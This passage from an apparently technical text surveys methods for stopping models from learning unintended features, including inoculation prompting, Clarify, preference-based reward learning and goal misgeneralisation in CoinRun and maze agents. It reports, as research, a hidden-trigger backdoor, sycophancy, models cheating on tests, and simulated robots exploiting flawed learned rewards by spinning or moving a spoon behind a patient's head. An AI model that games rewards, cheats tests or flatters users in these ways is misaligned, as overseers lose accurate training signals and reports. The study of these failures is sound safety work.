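In the two-weight model from earlier, the unintended feature is the first input number. The output's sensitivity to it is *w*₁, so the penalty is proportional to *w*₁². Every pair of weights with 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fits the labels, but only (0, 1) has a penalty of zero. Any positive λ therefore makes (0, 1) the unique best solution, even though the training data contain no conflict example. A small λ only makes gradient descent take longer to reach it.

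With photographs, someone has to mark every training picture, and the two features have to be in different parts of the picture. In HappyFaces, the word runs across the face, so some pixels may matter for both features. A hospital's colour cast affects every pixel of a tissue image, so there is no region to mark. RR-ClArC, one of the methods Delzer and Bender tested, avoids this problem by penalising a direction in the network's activations instead of a region of the picture.

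The penalty also measures sensitivity only near the training inputs. Suppose a nonlinear model outputs tanh(3*x*₁), which depends only on the unintended feature. At the training value *x*₁ = 2, the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.00007, so the penalty is close to zero, but the model still gives the wrong answer on every conflict input.

### Explanations as part of the input

Hase and Bansal distinguish three uses of an explanation. A developer can use it as a prior, which favours some models over others before any training on the labels. They put Ross and colleagues' penalty in this group. A developer can also use explanations as targets, by training the model to write the explanation as well as the label. In the studies of written explanations that Hase and Bansal reviewed, this didn't improve accuracy on the original task. Their own method uses explanations as inputs, which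 the model reads before it answers.

The experiments use sequences of 20 integers. The first number in each sequence is an index, such as 962, and the second is an indicator, either 1 or 2. The explanation for index 962 might be (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If the indicator is 1, the label depends on whether the sequence contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the label depends on whether there are more 17s than 27s. The other pair is a distractor and is just as easy to count.

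The training set had 5,000 sequences with 500 different indices. For each sequence, one network retrieved explanations from other training sequences and passed them, along with the sequence, to a RoBERTa model. With so many indices, RoBERTa reached only 62.2% accuracy without explanations, but over 98% with them. Training on ten times as many sequences without explanations gave 87.1%, so on this task adding explanations helped more than adding that many labeled sequences.

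The results were worse when Hase and Bansal asked whether explanations could make the model use the right pair of integers instead of the distractor. They varied how often the two pairs agreed in training and always tested on data in which they agreed half the time:

| Explanation given to the model | Pairs agree half the time in training | Pairs always agree in training |
|---|---|---|
| All four integers | Over 99% | About 75% |
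| Only the two integers that decide the label | About 75% | About 75% |

A model would score 75% if it answered 1 whenever either pair called for it, which is the same kind of rule as "happy if either feature is happy". This rule is right whenever the pairs agree and in half of the cases where they disagree.

Naming only the causal integers failed even when the pairs were uncorrelated. The model received them as two more numbers at the end of a list, marked off only by a separator. The hint looks as clear as possible to a person, but Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model would interpret it the same way. The model did learn to interpret the longer explanations, though another test suggests that this takes data. When Hase and Bansal added 5 to every integer in the explanations, the model struggled with a small training set but learned to decode them with a larger one.

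The longer explanations kept working at intermediate correlations and failed only when the pairs always agreed. I think this follows from the argument about tied rules. The model has to check the indicator to use the explanation properly, but checking it improves predictions only on sequences where the pairs disagree. Without such sequences, a model that ignores the indicator fits every label. A model can use or ignore an explanation given as input, so it can't learn from the labels how to interpret the explanation correctly unless the training data include some conflict examples.

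A model that already understands explanations doesn't have this problem. Hase and Bansal suggest that pretraining can teach a model to interpret explanations. This fits the later finding that instructions could change the feature a language model learned from completely ambiguous examples.

Explanations produced no statistically significant gain on three existing datasets, one about whether one sentence implies another and two about relations between people or things named in a text. The differences ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 percentage points, while doubling one training set from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added about 1.3 points. However, two of the datasets had only 203 and 169 explanations, and the tests measured ordinary held-out accuracy, so they could easily have missed a change in which feature a model used.

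### Clarify: describing a model's mistakes

People often find it hard to say what makes a bird a waterbird, but easier to notice that a classifier keeps failing on pictures with trees. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets a person describe a trained image classifier's mistakes in a few words, then uses the description to reweight the original training data.

The interface shows validation pictures from one class at a time, with those the model classified correctly on the left and those it got wrong on the right. In the paper's example, a classifier should distinguish squares from ovals but relies on colour. All the pictures shown are of squares, but those on the left are blue and those on the right are red. The person completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it", in this case with "red".

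The system then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to find the pictures that match the description. If *e*ᵢ is the vector for a picture and *e*ₜ the vector for the text, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim = (*e*ᵢ · *e*ₜ) / (|*e*ᵢ| |*e*ₜ|)

Pictures above a threshold count as matches. The interface shows how this divides the validation pictures and scores, from 0 to 1, how well the description separates errors from correct predictions. A low score may mean the person noticed the wrong pattern. If the pictures are sorted badly, the wording probably doesn't work well with CLIP, and "crimson" might do better than "red".

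For retraining, the system applies the same description and threshold to the training pictures of that class. This gives a matching set *D*₊ and a non-matching set *D*₋, and the system fits a new last layer on a frozen network by minimising

max( L(*D*₊), L(*D*₋) )

where L is the average loss over a set. This is a form of Group DRO in which a short phrase replaces the group labels. On Waterbirds, suppose someone writes "forest" for the waterbird class and CLIP sorts the pictures perfectly into 56 waterbirds on land and about 1,050 on water. Each of the 56 pictures contributes 1/56 of its set's average loss, compared with about 1/1,106 of the average for the whole class. When the small set has the higher loss, each of its pictures therefore counts about 20 times as much as before.

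#### The user study

Lee, Lam and colleagues asked 26 non-experts to use Clarify on Waterbirds and on the CelebA task of recognising blond hair. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each dataset. The table compares the retrained classifiers with others built on the same CLIP network:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
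| Ordinary training | 63.4% | 96.0% | 31.1% | 95.4% |
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 48.6% | 95.2% | 65.8% | 93.4% |
| Clarify, mean of participants | 69.8% | 84.1% | 83.7% | 93.2% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 78.7% | 90.8% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 88.1% | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Clarify needs only a phrase instead of the group labels that the last two methods use. Some participants also noticed problems that the benchmark's designers hadn't listed, for example that the classifier often failed on "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair.

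The paper reports an overall gain in worst-group accuracy of 17.1%, but the gain depends on the baseline. The gain over the better of the two ordinary classifiers above was 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 17.9 on CelebA. Average accuracy on Waterbirds also fell by about 12 points. That drop doesn't seem inevitable, since Clarify reached 81.8% in the worst group and 96.8% on average with a larger CLIP network.

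More seriously, the mean for participants uses each person's best phrase, as measured by worst-group accuracy. A real user wouldn't have the group labels needed to pick that phrase and would have to rely on the interface's own score, which sometimes ranked other phrases higher. The figures therefore show that most people wrote at least one useful description, but they overstate the accuracy people would get by choosing for themselves.

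#### ImageNet

On ImageNet, nobody knew the unintended features in advance. Lee, Lam and colleagues did the annotation themselves and found 31 patterns of error. For instance, their classifier recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed every car's sliding door in the validation images. Retraining with all 31 descriptions raised average accuracy on the difficult subsets from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

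They also tried Bias-to-Text, which automatically finds keywords for errors. Its highest-scoring keywords often just described the class, such as "goat" for the bighorn sheep. The subsets it found were much easier to begin with, at 45.2% accuracy, and retraining on them lowered accuracy slightly, to 44.3%. Human judgement therefore added something here, although it came from experts who had designed the system.

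Clarify needs conflict examples in both the validation set and the training set. If the validation set has none, the model makes no revealing errors for a person to describe. CLIP then sorts the training images by whether they match the description, and without conflict examples one of the two groups would be empty. If every labelled waterbird appeared on water, for example, the description "forest" would match no waterbirds, or only a few that CLIP had sorted wrongly.

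### Inoculation prompting

A developer who already knows the unintended feature can also name it to a language model during training and leave the instruction out afterwards. The developer keeps the training responses unchanged but adds to each prompt a sentence that requests the unwanted behaviour or describes the unwanted correlation. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) both published this technique in October 2025 under the name *Inoculation Prompting*.

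The sentence requests behaviour the developer doesn't want, which seems counterproductive. The proposed explanation is that the sentence already makes the model's behaviour match the training data, so the model's errors are small and training changes its default behaviour less.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When the training prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training responses were the same in every case, so the prompt alone determined which trait the model adopted.

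#### The sentiment experiment

Wichers and colleagues applied the technique to confounded input features. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned the ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0, 1 or 2. The prompt listed the topics of each review, which made the correlation easy to learn. The test data reversed this correlation, so reviews that mentioned the ambiance had the lower ratings.

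The inoculation prompt stated the correlation, for example "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews". The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation, averaged over at least ten training runs. Even the worst prompt did substantially better than ordinary training with a cautionary instruction added at test time. Describing the correlation worked better than ordering the model to follow it ("Give reviews with the ambiance category…").

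Control prompts of the same form that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than the prompts about ambiance. So the developer has to name the right feature, and the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt between training and testing. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues likewise found that a prompt mentioning errors in the code prevented most of this, whereas a similarly worded placebo did not.

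The ratings helped the model somewhat in the sentiment experiment. Ambiance separates high ratings from low ones but doesn't distinguish a 3 from a 4, so the model had to use the sentiment anyway to fit the labels. HappyFaces is harder in this respect because a model can fit the labels using the written word alone.

#### A simple model of the effect

Wichers and colleagues describe the mechanism with a short formula. Let *T*₀ be how often the model shows a trait before training, *T*ₛ how often it does so when given the inoculation prompt, and *T** how often the training data show it. If training fits the data perfectly, the rate afterwards, without the prompt, is

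*T*₀ + *k* (*T** − *T*ₛ)

The factor *k* measures how well changes learned with the prompt carry over when the prompt is absent. A value of 1 means they carry over fully.

Suppose two traits each start at 10% and appear in 90% of the training data. One is wanted and the other isn't. The prompt affects only the unwanted one, and *k* is 0.8 whenever the training prompt differs from the test prompt:

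| Training prompt | Unwanted trait with this prompt, before training | Unwanted trait at test | Wanted trait at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at test | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Unrelated sentence | 10% | 74% | 74% |
| Weak inoculation prompt | 50% | 42% | 74% |
| Strong inoculation prompt | 90% | 10% | 74% |

The formula suggests choosing the prompt that elicits the most unwanted behaviour before training, which takes much less compute to check than running the training. This measure correlated with how well a prompt worked at 0.90 in the sentiment experiment and at 0.57 to 0.69 in three others. It can't be the whole explanation, because in a coding experiment with a base model, inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour even though none of the prompts had elicited it beforehand.

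The prompt can also suppress a trait the developer wants if that trait tends to occur with the unwanted one. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training responses were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playful responses during training prevented the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy, because playful responses are often empathetic. When the two traits were playfulness and brevity, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness and almost none of the brevity.

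### Criticism and later tests

The second row of the table shows an effect that is easy to mistake for inoculation. A sentence unrelated to the unwanted trait lowers that trait from 90% to 74%, because the model partly learns to show its new behaviour only when the sentence is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), who also co-wrote Tan and colleagues' paper, call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They examined seven inoculation setups and concluded that researchers can misread their results if they don't control for the change of prompt between training and testing.

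Conditionalization affects wanted traits too, as the last column of the table shows. It might explain why the model that Tan and colleagues inoculated against Spanish learned to write in capitals less well, a result they had found puzzling. Riché and Warncke report that varying the wording of the inoculation prompt across training examples reduces the problem, presumably because the model can't tie its behaviour to one fixed sentence.

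The results for the wrong-concept and placebo prompts partly address this criticism. These prompts are also fixed sentences, so conditionalization should affect them about as much as the relevant prompts, but they worked far less well. The meaning of the prompt therefore matters. The share of the published benefit that comes from meaning rather than conditionalization probably varies between experiments.

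Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has been the hardest case. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on conversations in which the user proposed an answer to a maths problem and was always right, so agreeing with the user and checking the maths were completely correlated. Most prompts that told the model to treat the user's answer as correct reduced sycophancy, but the effect depended on the exact wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, a later conference paper, rebuilt the test to rule out shortcuts. It reported that inoculated models rarely made a genuine correction, which matters because a useful model has to give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with the wrong one.

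Safety training can also stop an inoculation prompt from working. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to bring out harmful behaviour often didn't, possibly because the model refused. In a test of ten rephrasings, asking the model to play a villainous adviser produced the most harmful behaviour.

#### Suppressed traits can return

Inoculation changes what a model does by default, but the model can still show the suppressed trait. Tan and colleagues brought it back fairly easily with other system prompts. The models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers again after a short statement about the security of their code, even though that statement didn't appear in training and didn't ask for harmful answers. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the model more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour on request.

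*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied which prompts bring back behaviour suppressed by inoculation prompting. Prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they put the model into an internal state close to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in two sizes of one model, but it fits the idea that the model has learned to show the behaviour in a certain context.

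If so, a developer could use a context that users are unlikely to recreate. A pilot for *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) put a reserved token, which serves as a password, into the inoculation prompt. Afterwards, the unwanted trait scored 74.4 when the prompt contained the token and 57.1 points lower when it didn't. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a trained label. In models trained to cheat in tests, other prompts triggered less cheating after this method than after other inoculation methods. But on the sycophancy task, models trained with the label agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with a written instruction.

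### What the person has to know

The forms of feedback require different knowledge, and only some of them can separate features that are completely correlated in the labelled data:

| Feedback | What the person must know | Completely correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on parts of the input | The unintended feature and its place in each input | Can separate them if they occupy different places |
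| Explanation or instruction naming the intended feature | The intended feature | Can separate them if the model already understands the explanation |
| Clarify | Only that something is wrong, plus a pattern in the errors | Can't separate them without conflict examples |
| Inoculation prompting | The unintended feature or trait | Can sometimes separate them, as in the Spanish experiment |

Designers usually know which feature they intend, and naming it also excludes features they haven't thought of. In HappyFaces with a coloured border, "judge only by the face" leaves one of the 64 rules, while "ignore the writing" leaves four because the classifier can still use the border. A penalty or an inoculation prompt also covers only the unintended features that someone has listed.

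However, an inoculation prompt can be somewhat vague. Tan and colleagues built a dataset in which a hidden trigger phrase accompanied every example of insecure code. Without inoculation, the phrase later made the model give harmful answers. A prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented most of these answers, while one that called the model evil without mentioning a trigger was much less effective. A developer would therefore have needed to know what kind of feature to name, but not the exact phrase or which examples were poisoned.

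Clarify requires the least prior knowledge and could supply the missing name of the feature. A person who finds that a classifier fails on pictures with trees can then use that description in another method or collect more pictures with trees.

Inoculation might also help when the unintended feature is the labeller's judgement. The engineer who overlooks subtle bugs can't label them correctly or point to them in the code, but can still describe the unintended rule. A developer could train the model with the instruction "give the verdict this engineer would give" and later ask whether the code is correct. The experiments above don't test this, and the sycophancy results give reason to doubt it would be enough. A model could stop copying the engineer's verdicts without getting better at reporting the bugs.

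## Reward models and agents trained on confounded goals

A classifier only labels the inputs it receives, so the damage from learning the wrong feature depends on how many of those inputs are conflict examples. A system that uses the learned feature as a goal acts to bring that feature about, and its actions can create conflict examples that were never in the training data.

Suppose a robot arm receives the learned reward

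progress + 0.05 × speed

where progress towards a target runs from 0 to 1, and speed is an unintended feature that was slightly higher in the good examples. If the arm never moved faster than 2 in those examples, speed changed the reward by at most 0.1, and the reward ranked nearly all of them correctly. But if the arm can spin at a speed of 50, spinning earns 2.5 without any progress, while reaching the target at a normal speed earns at most 1.1. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, would favour the spinning.

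The wrong goal can come from the reward model, which learns from people's judgements how to score behaviour. Even when the reward is correct, the agent may learn to pursue something else that always accompanied it in training.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to write a formula for good behaviour. In preference learning, a person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent observed and did, and a reward model *r* learns to predict the choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model:

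P(A preferred to B) = e^(*r*(A)) / (e^(*r*(A)) + e^(*r*(B)))

Dividing through by e^(*r*(A)) shows that this probability depends only on the difference *r*(A) − *r*(B). Training adjusts *r* to make the person's actual choices as probable as possible.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows it picking up either a large red box or a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large red one. Suppose that the reward is *w*₁ × size + *w*₂ × redness, and that each feature is either 1 or 0. The large red box then scores *w*₁ + *w*₂ and the small blue box scores 0, so the comparisons say nothing about how to divide the sum between the two weights:

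| Weights for size and redness | Chance of preferring large red to small blue | Chance of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 95% | 95% |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 95% | 50% |
| (0, 3) | 95% | 5% |

More comparisons of the same kind would push the sum higher without dividing it.

### Accurate reward models that produce bad policies

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem "reward confusion". Tien, He and colleagues published the first systematic study, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used simulated robots with a known true reward, so they could generate the preferences automatically and check the results.

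For each task, they produced 324 trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to an expert's behaviour. Comparing every pair gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a reward model on these, then trained an agent on the learned reward for a million steps:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Agent's success with the learned reward | Agent's success with the true reward |
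|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing agents higher than the successful ones, so the problem was in the reward models, not the agents' training. In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. Joint speed correlated only slightly with the true reward in the data, but the agent could move its joints far faster than in any recorded trajectory, as in the invented example above.

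In nearly all the feeding task's trajectories, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position fell together. Only the signed difference keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the agent learned to move the spoon behind the patient's head.

Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input helped a lot in the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, because the true reward there also depends on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, so the designers couldn't remove it.

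Held-out accuracy was a poor guide to choosing a reward model. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data. Errors by a simulated user, who chose the worse trajectory in just under 3% of comparisons, also did a lot of damage, though test accuracy stayed high.

#### Collecting comparisons from the trained agent

Tien and colleagues tried to correct a reward model by adding comparisons of the agent's own trajectories, but after 50 rounds the agent still performed badly and the reward model still had a very low test error. The method relies on the fact that an agent exploiting a wrong feature produces the examples needed to correct it. For example, a person who compares a spinning arm with one that reaches the target will prefer the second, and that choice is evidence against rewarding speed. In each round, they sampled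 ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the agent.

They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and it doesn't show why the new comparisons failed to help. The comparisons may have been diluted, as Chew and Wang found in active learning, where a small batch of informative examples had little effect on a network trained mostly on older data. Penalising the agent for leaving the training distribution also failed. The penalty relied on another learned model, which the agent exploited too.

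This problem did not arise in a simulated running robot task, where the learned reward was roughly right with 7,140 comparisons or more. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received directly as an input.

### Adding a reason to each preference

Hwang and colleagues developed ReCouPLe to train a reward model using the reasons people give for their preferences. For example, a person who prefers the large red box could add "because it is larger". A frozen language model, T5, turns the task description into a vector **θ** and the reason into a vector **ψ**. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into a vector **φ**, and the reward is the inner product **φ** · **θ**.

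ReCouPLe splits this reward into a part along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

*r*_reason = (**φ** · **ψ**)(**ψ** · **θ**) / |**ψ**|²

*r*_rest = **φ** · **θ** − *r*_reason

If the person prefers A to B, the main version of the method minimises

−log P_reason(A preferred to B) + λ (*r*_rest(A) − *r*_rest(B))²

The first term applies the Bradley-Terry formula to *r*_reason alone, so the part of the reward along the reason has to explain the choice. The second term penalises any difference between the trajectories in the rest of the reward. A further penalty limits *r*_reason's share of the total reward, which keeps the model from putting the whole reward there.

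For example, let **ψ** = (1, 0) and **θ** = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the encoder maps A to (2, 1) and B to (0, −1). The total rewards differ by 2.8, so an ordinary reward model would already predict the choice with 94% probability. ReCouPLe counts only the 1.6 from the first coordinate, which gives 83%. It also penalises the remaining difference of 1.2, so training makes the first coordinate account for more of the choice.

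#### Why the encoder learns size

This loss does not force the first coordinate to represent size. The encoder starts with no link between the word "larger" and what a large cube looks like. If red and large always occurred together in the training data, the encoder could put redness on the reason's axis and satisfy every term of the loss equally well.

In a simulation by Hwang and colleagues, the choice of tasks provided the information needed to distinguish size from colour. A robot had to manipulate the larger of two cubes by picking it up, pushing it, placing it or pulling it. The larger cube was always red when picking and pulling, and always blue when placing and pushing, so size and colour were completely correlated within each task but not across tasks. Since every comparison came with the same reason, one axis had to rank large red above small blue in some tasks and large blue above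 small red in others. A single rule based on size satisfies both rankings, while a rule based on colour would have to change with the task.

The reasons seem to work by linking conflict examples across tasks. An ordinary multi-task reward model is trained on the same preference comparisons but scores each task along a different direction, which probably makes it easier to learn a separate colour rule for each task. In all its comparisons, the paper trains ReCouPLe on at least two tasks, so the results don't show how a reason would affect learning on a single task with a complete correlation.

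#### Results and comparison with feedback on single features

Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models after swapping the colours. A model that judged only by size would score 100% on this test, and one that judged only by colour would score 0%. These are the results for pairs of tasks, where the input was either a list of the cubes' properties or a camera image:

| Reward model | Properties: pick | Properties: place | Images: pick | Images: push |
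|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one task | 54.0% | 83.0% | 16.7% | 61.0% |
| Preferences, two tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
| Feature feedback, two tasks | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, equal remainders | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |

The looser version lets the remainders differ, as long as the part along the reason differs more.

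With four tasks and images, average accuracy rose from 70.5% without reasons to 98.5% with either version of ReCouPLe. With lists of properties instead of images, the main version raised it only from 86.4% to 87.8%. In the colour-swapped scenes, agents trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the other rewards.

The "feature feedback" row adapts a method that Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024. In their method, each item has a list of hand-designed features, and a person marks which ones are relevant and compares the two items on each of these. In the box example, marking colour as irrelevant would set *w*₂ to zero and remove the ambiguity immediately, because the number that represents colour is already labelled. But somebody has to write the list and measure every feature on it.

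Hwang and colleagues had no such list, so their adaptation adds a loss that trains the model to rank the two trajectories correctly along **ψ**. The total reward can still use any other direction, including one for colour. Removing ReCouPLe's constraint on the remainder had a similar effect, lowering average accuracy on two colour-swapped tasks from 87.2% to 72.6%. The constraint therefore matters as much as the reason. But the comparison doesn't test Peng and colleagues' original method, which would have had access to the cubes' sizes and colours.

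A person wouldn't need to explain every choice. Accuracy on the colour-swapped picking task was 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, and 82.0% when all of them did. Replacing the single stock sentence with 16 paraphrases raised accuracy to 86.7%.

In another simulated pair of tasks, the background colour matched the preferences, and the simulated user's reasons varied between comparisons, with four or five different reasons per task. After the experimenters swapped the backgrounds, the looser version of ReCouPLe scored 79.3% and 90.0%, while ordinary single-task models scored 23.3% and 11.3%. The looser version did better than the main version, probably because the trajectories also differed in legitimate ways that the stated reason didn't mention.

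A program generated all the preferences and reasons in these experiments. People sometimes give a reason that is incomplete or that didn't drive their choice, and ReCouPLe would then train the reward on the wrong axis.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

Even a perfect reward can leave the agent's goal undetermined. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" required the same behaviour.

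When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour fits the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent heading for the end of the level often runs into one. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. It didn't seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it.

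#### What a few moved coins did

The training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. Such a small share may have been enough because the game can generate a very large number of levels, which would make the exceptions much harder to memorise than the 56 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

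*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that location was harder to unlearn in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. When they placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

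#### Which unintended goal an agent learns

"Go to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent might have been moving right or heading for the wall behind the coin. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent passed through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agent had two learned parts, an actor that selects moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall and did not change discernibly when the agent saw a coin. The actor and critic had therefore learned different unintended features from the same rewards.

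Another maze tested colour against shape. The goal in training was always a yellow diagonal line, and in the test the agent could go to a yellow gem or a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour.

Later experiments found the opposite tendency, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, then gave them a choice between pairs of other objects. Of the individual features, crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. The particular shapes and colours seem to matter more than any general preference between shape and colour.

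The agents' choices were orderly even though training had never constrained them. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, similar to the strengths of text features described earlier. The scores predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit.

Agents retrained to reach a new object also continued to value features of the old one. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new object's other feature. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would tend to learn less about rings than one trained first on black crosses. Retraining an agent on a corrected goal may therefore leave part of the old goal in place, especially if the two goals overlap.

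### Searching for the levels that separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues knew that the coin's position mattered. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tried to find the informative levels without knowing this.

In a maze where the intended goal is to reach the cheese, a proxy goal might be to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount *C*. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

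Ordinary training maximises the average return, meaning the total reward in a level with later rewards counting for less. Minimax regret training uses a different objective. The regret of a policy π in a level is

regret(π, level) = best possible return in the level − return of π

and training looks for

minimise over π: max over distributions of levels: average regret of π

In practice, one part of the training program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them.

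Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of the training levels, and an agent that pursues the proxy gets a return of 1 in ordinary levels and 0 in distinguishing ones:

| Agent pursues | Average return in training | Highest average regret the adversary can produce |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | 1.00 | 0 |
| The proxy | 0.99 | 1 |

Under ordinary training, an agent gains only 0.01 by switching to the intended goal, and a difference that small is easy to miss in real training. Under minimax regret, the adversary can choose to use only levels that distinguish the intended goal from the other one, which raises the difference to 1.

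Choosing levels with high regret also works better than choosing levels with low returns. An adversary that looked for low returns could fill the training set with mazes in which no agent can reach the cheese. The best possible return in such a maze is zero, so its regret is zero and an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

#### The two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that training finds a policy within a small distance ε of the best value of its objective. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, ordinary training can return a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly whenever distinguishing levels make up at most a share ε of the training levels. If they make up a share β of the levels the agent meets later, this policy's return across those later levels is more than β*C* below the best possible. For example, if ε = 0.02, 1% of training levels are distinguishing,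 β = 0.9 and *C* = 0.5, the shortfall is more than 0.45. Like the earlier theorems about agents, this one shows only that the bad outcome is possible.

A policy that is optimal in every level has zero regret, so a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum has an average regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels the adversary could choose. This guarantees that its average return is within ε of the best possible on those levels.

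#### Results by share of distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three kinds of maze and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested two adversaries. PLR⊥ stores the levels with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes random changes to stored levels. Each adversary either calculated each level's best possible return exactly or estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

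| Maze | Proxy goal | Share that ordinary training needed | Minimax regret training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All versions worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Worked at lower shares than ordinary training |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL worked with exact regret but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

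ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero. Ordinary training in two of these mazes needed about five times the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, so 2% isn't a general threshold.

PLR⊥ can only reuse levels that it has already drawn, so it can't help when the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels. ACCEL's standard changes to levels never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a separate test with changes that could do this, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even when the training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

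Keys and Chests shows why estimating regret is difficult. The agent earns reward by opening chests and needs a key for each one. Ordinary levels have three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests, and an agent that keeps collecting keys wastes time. Suppose the best possible return in such a level is 3 but the agent has never got more than 1 there. If it gets 1 again, the true regret is 2, but an estimate based on the agent's best past return is zero, so the adversary discards a level it should keep.

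#### When the reward is also uncertain

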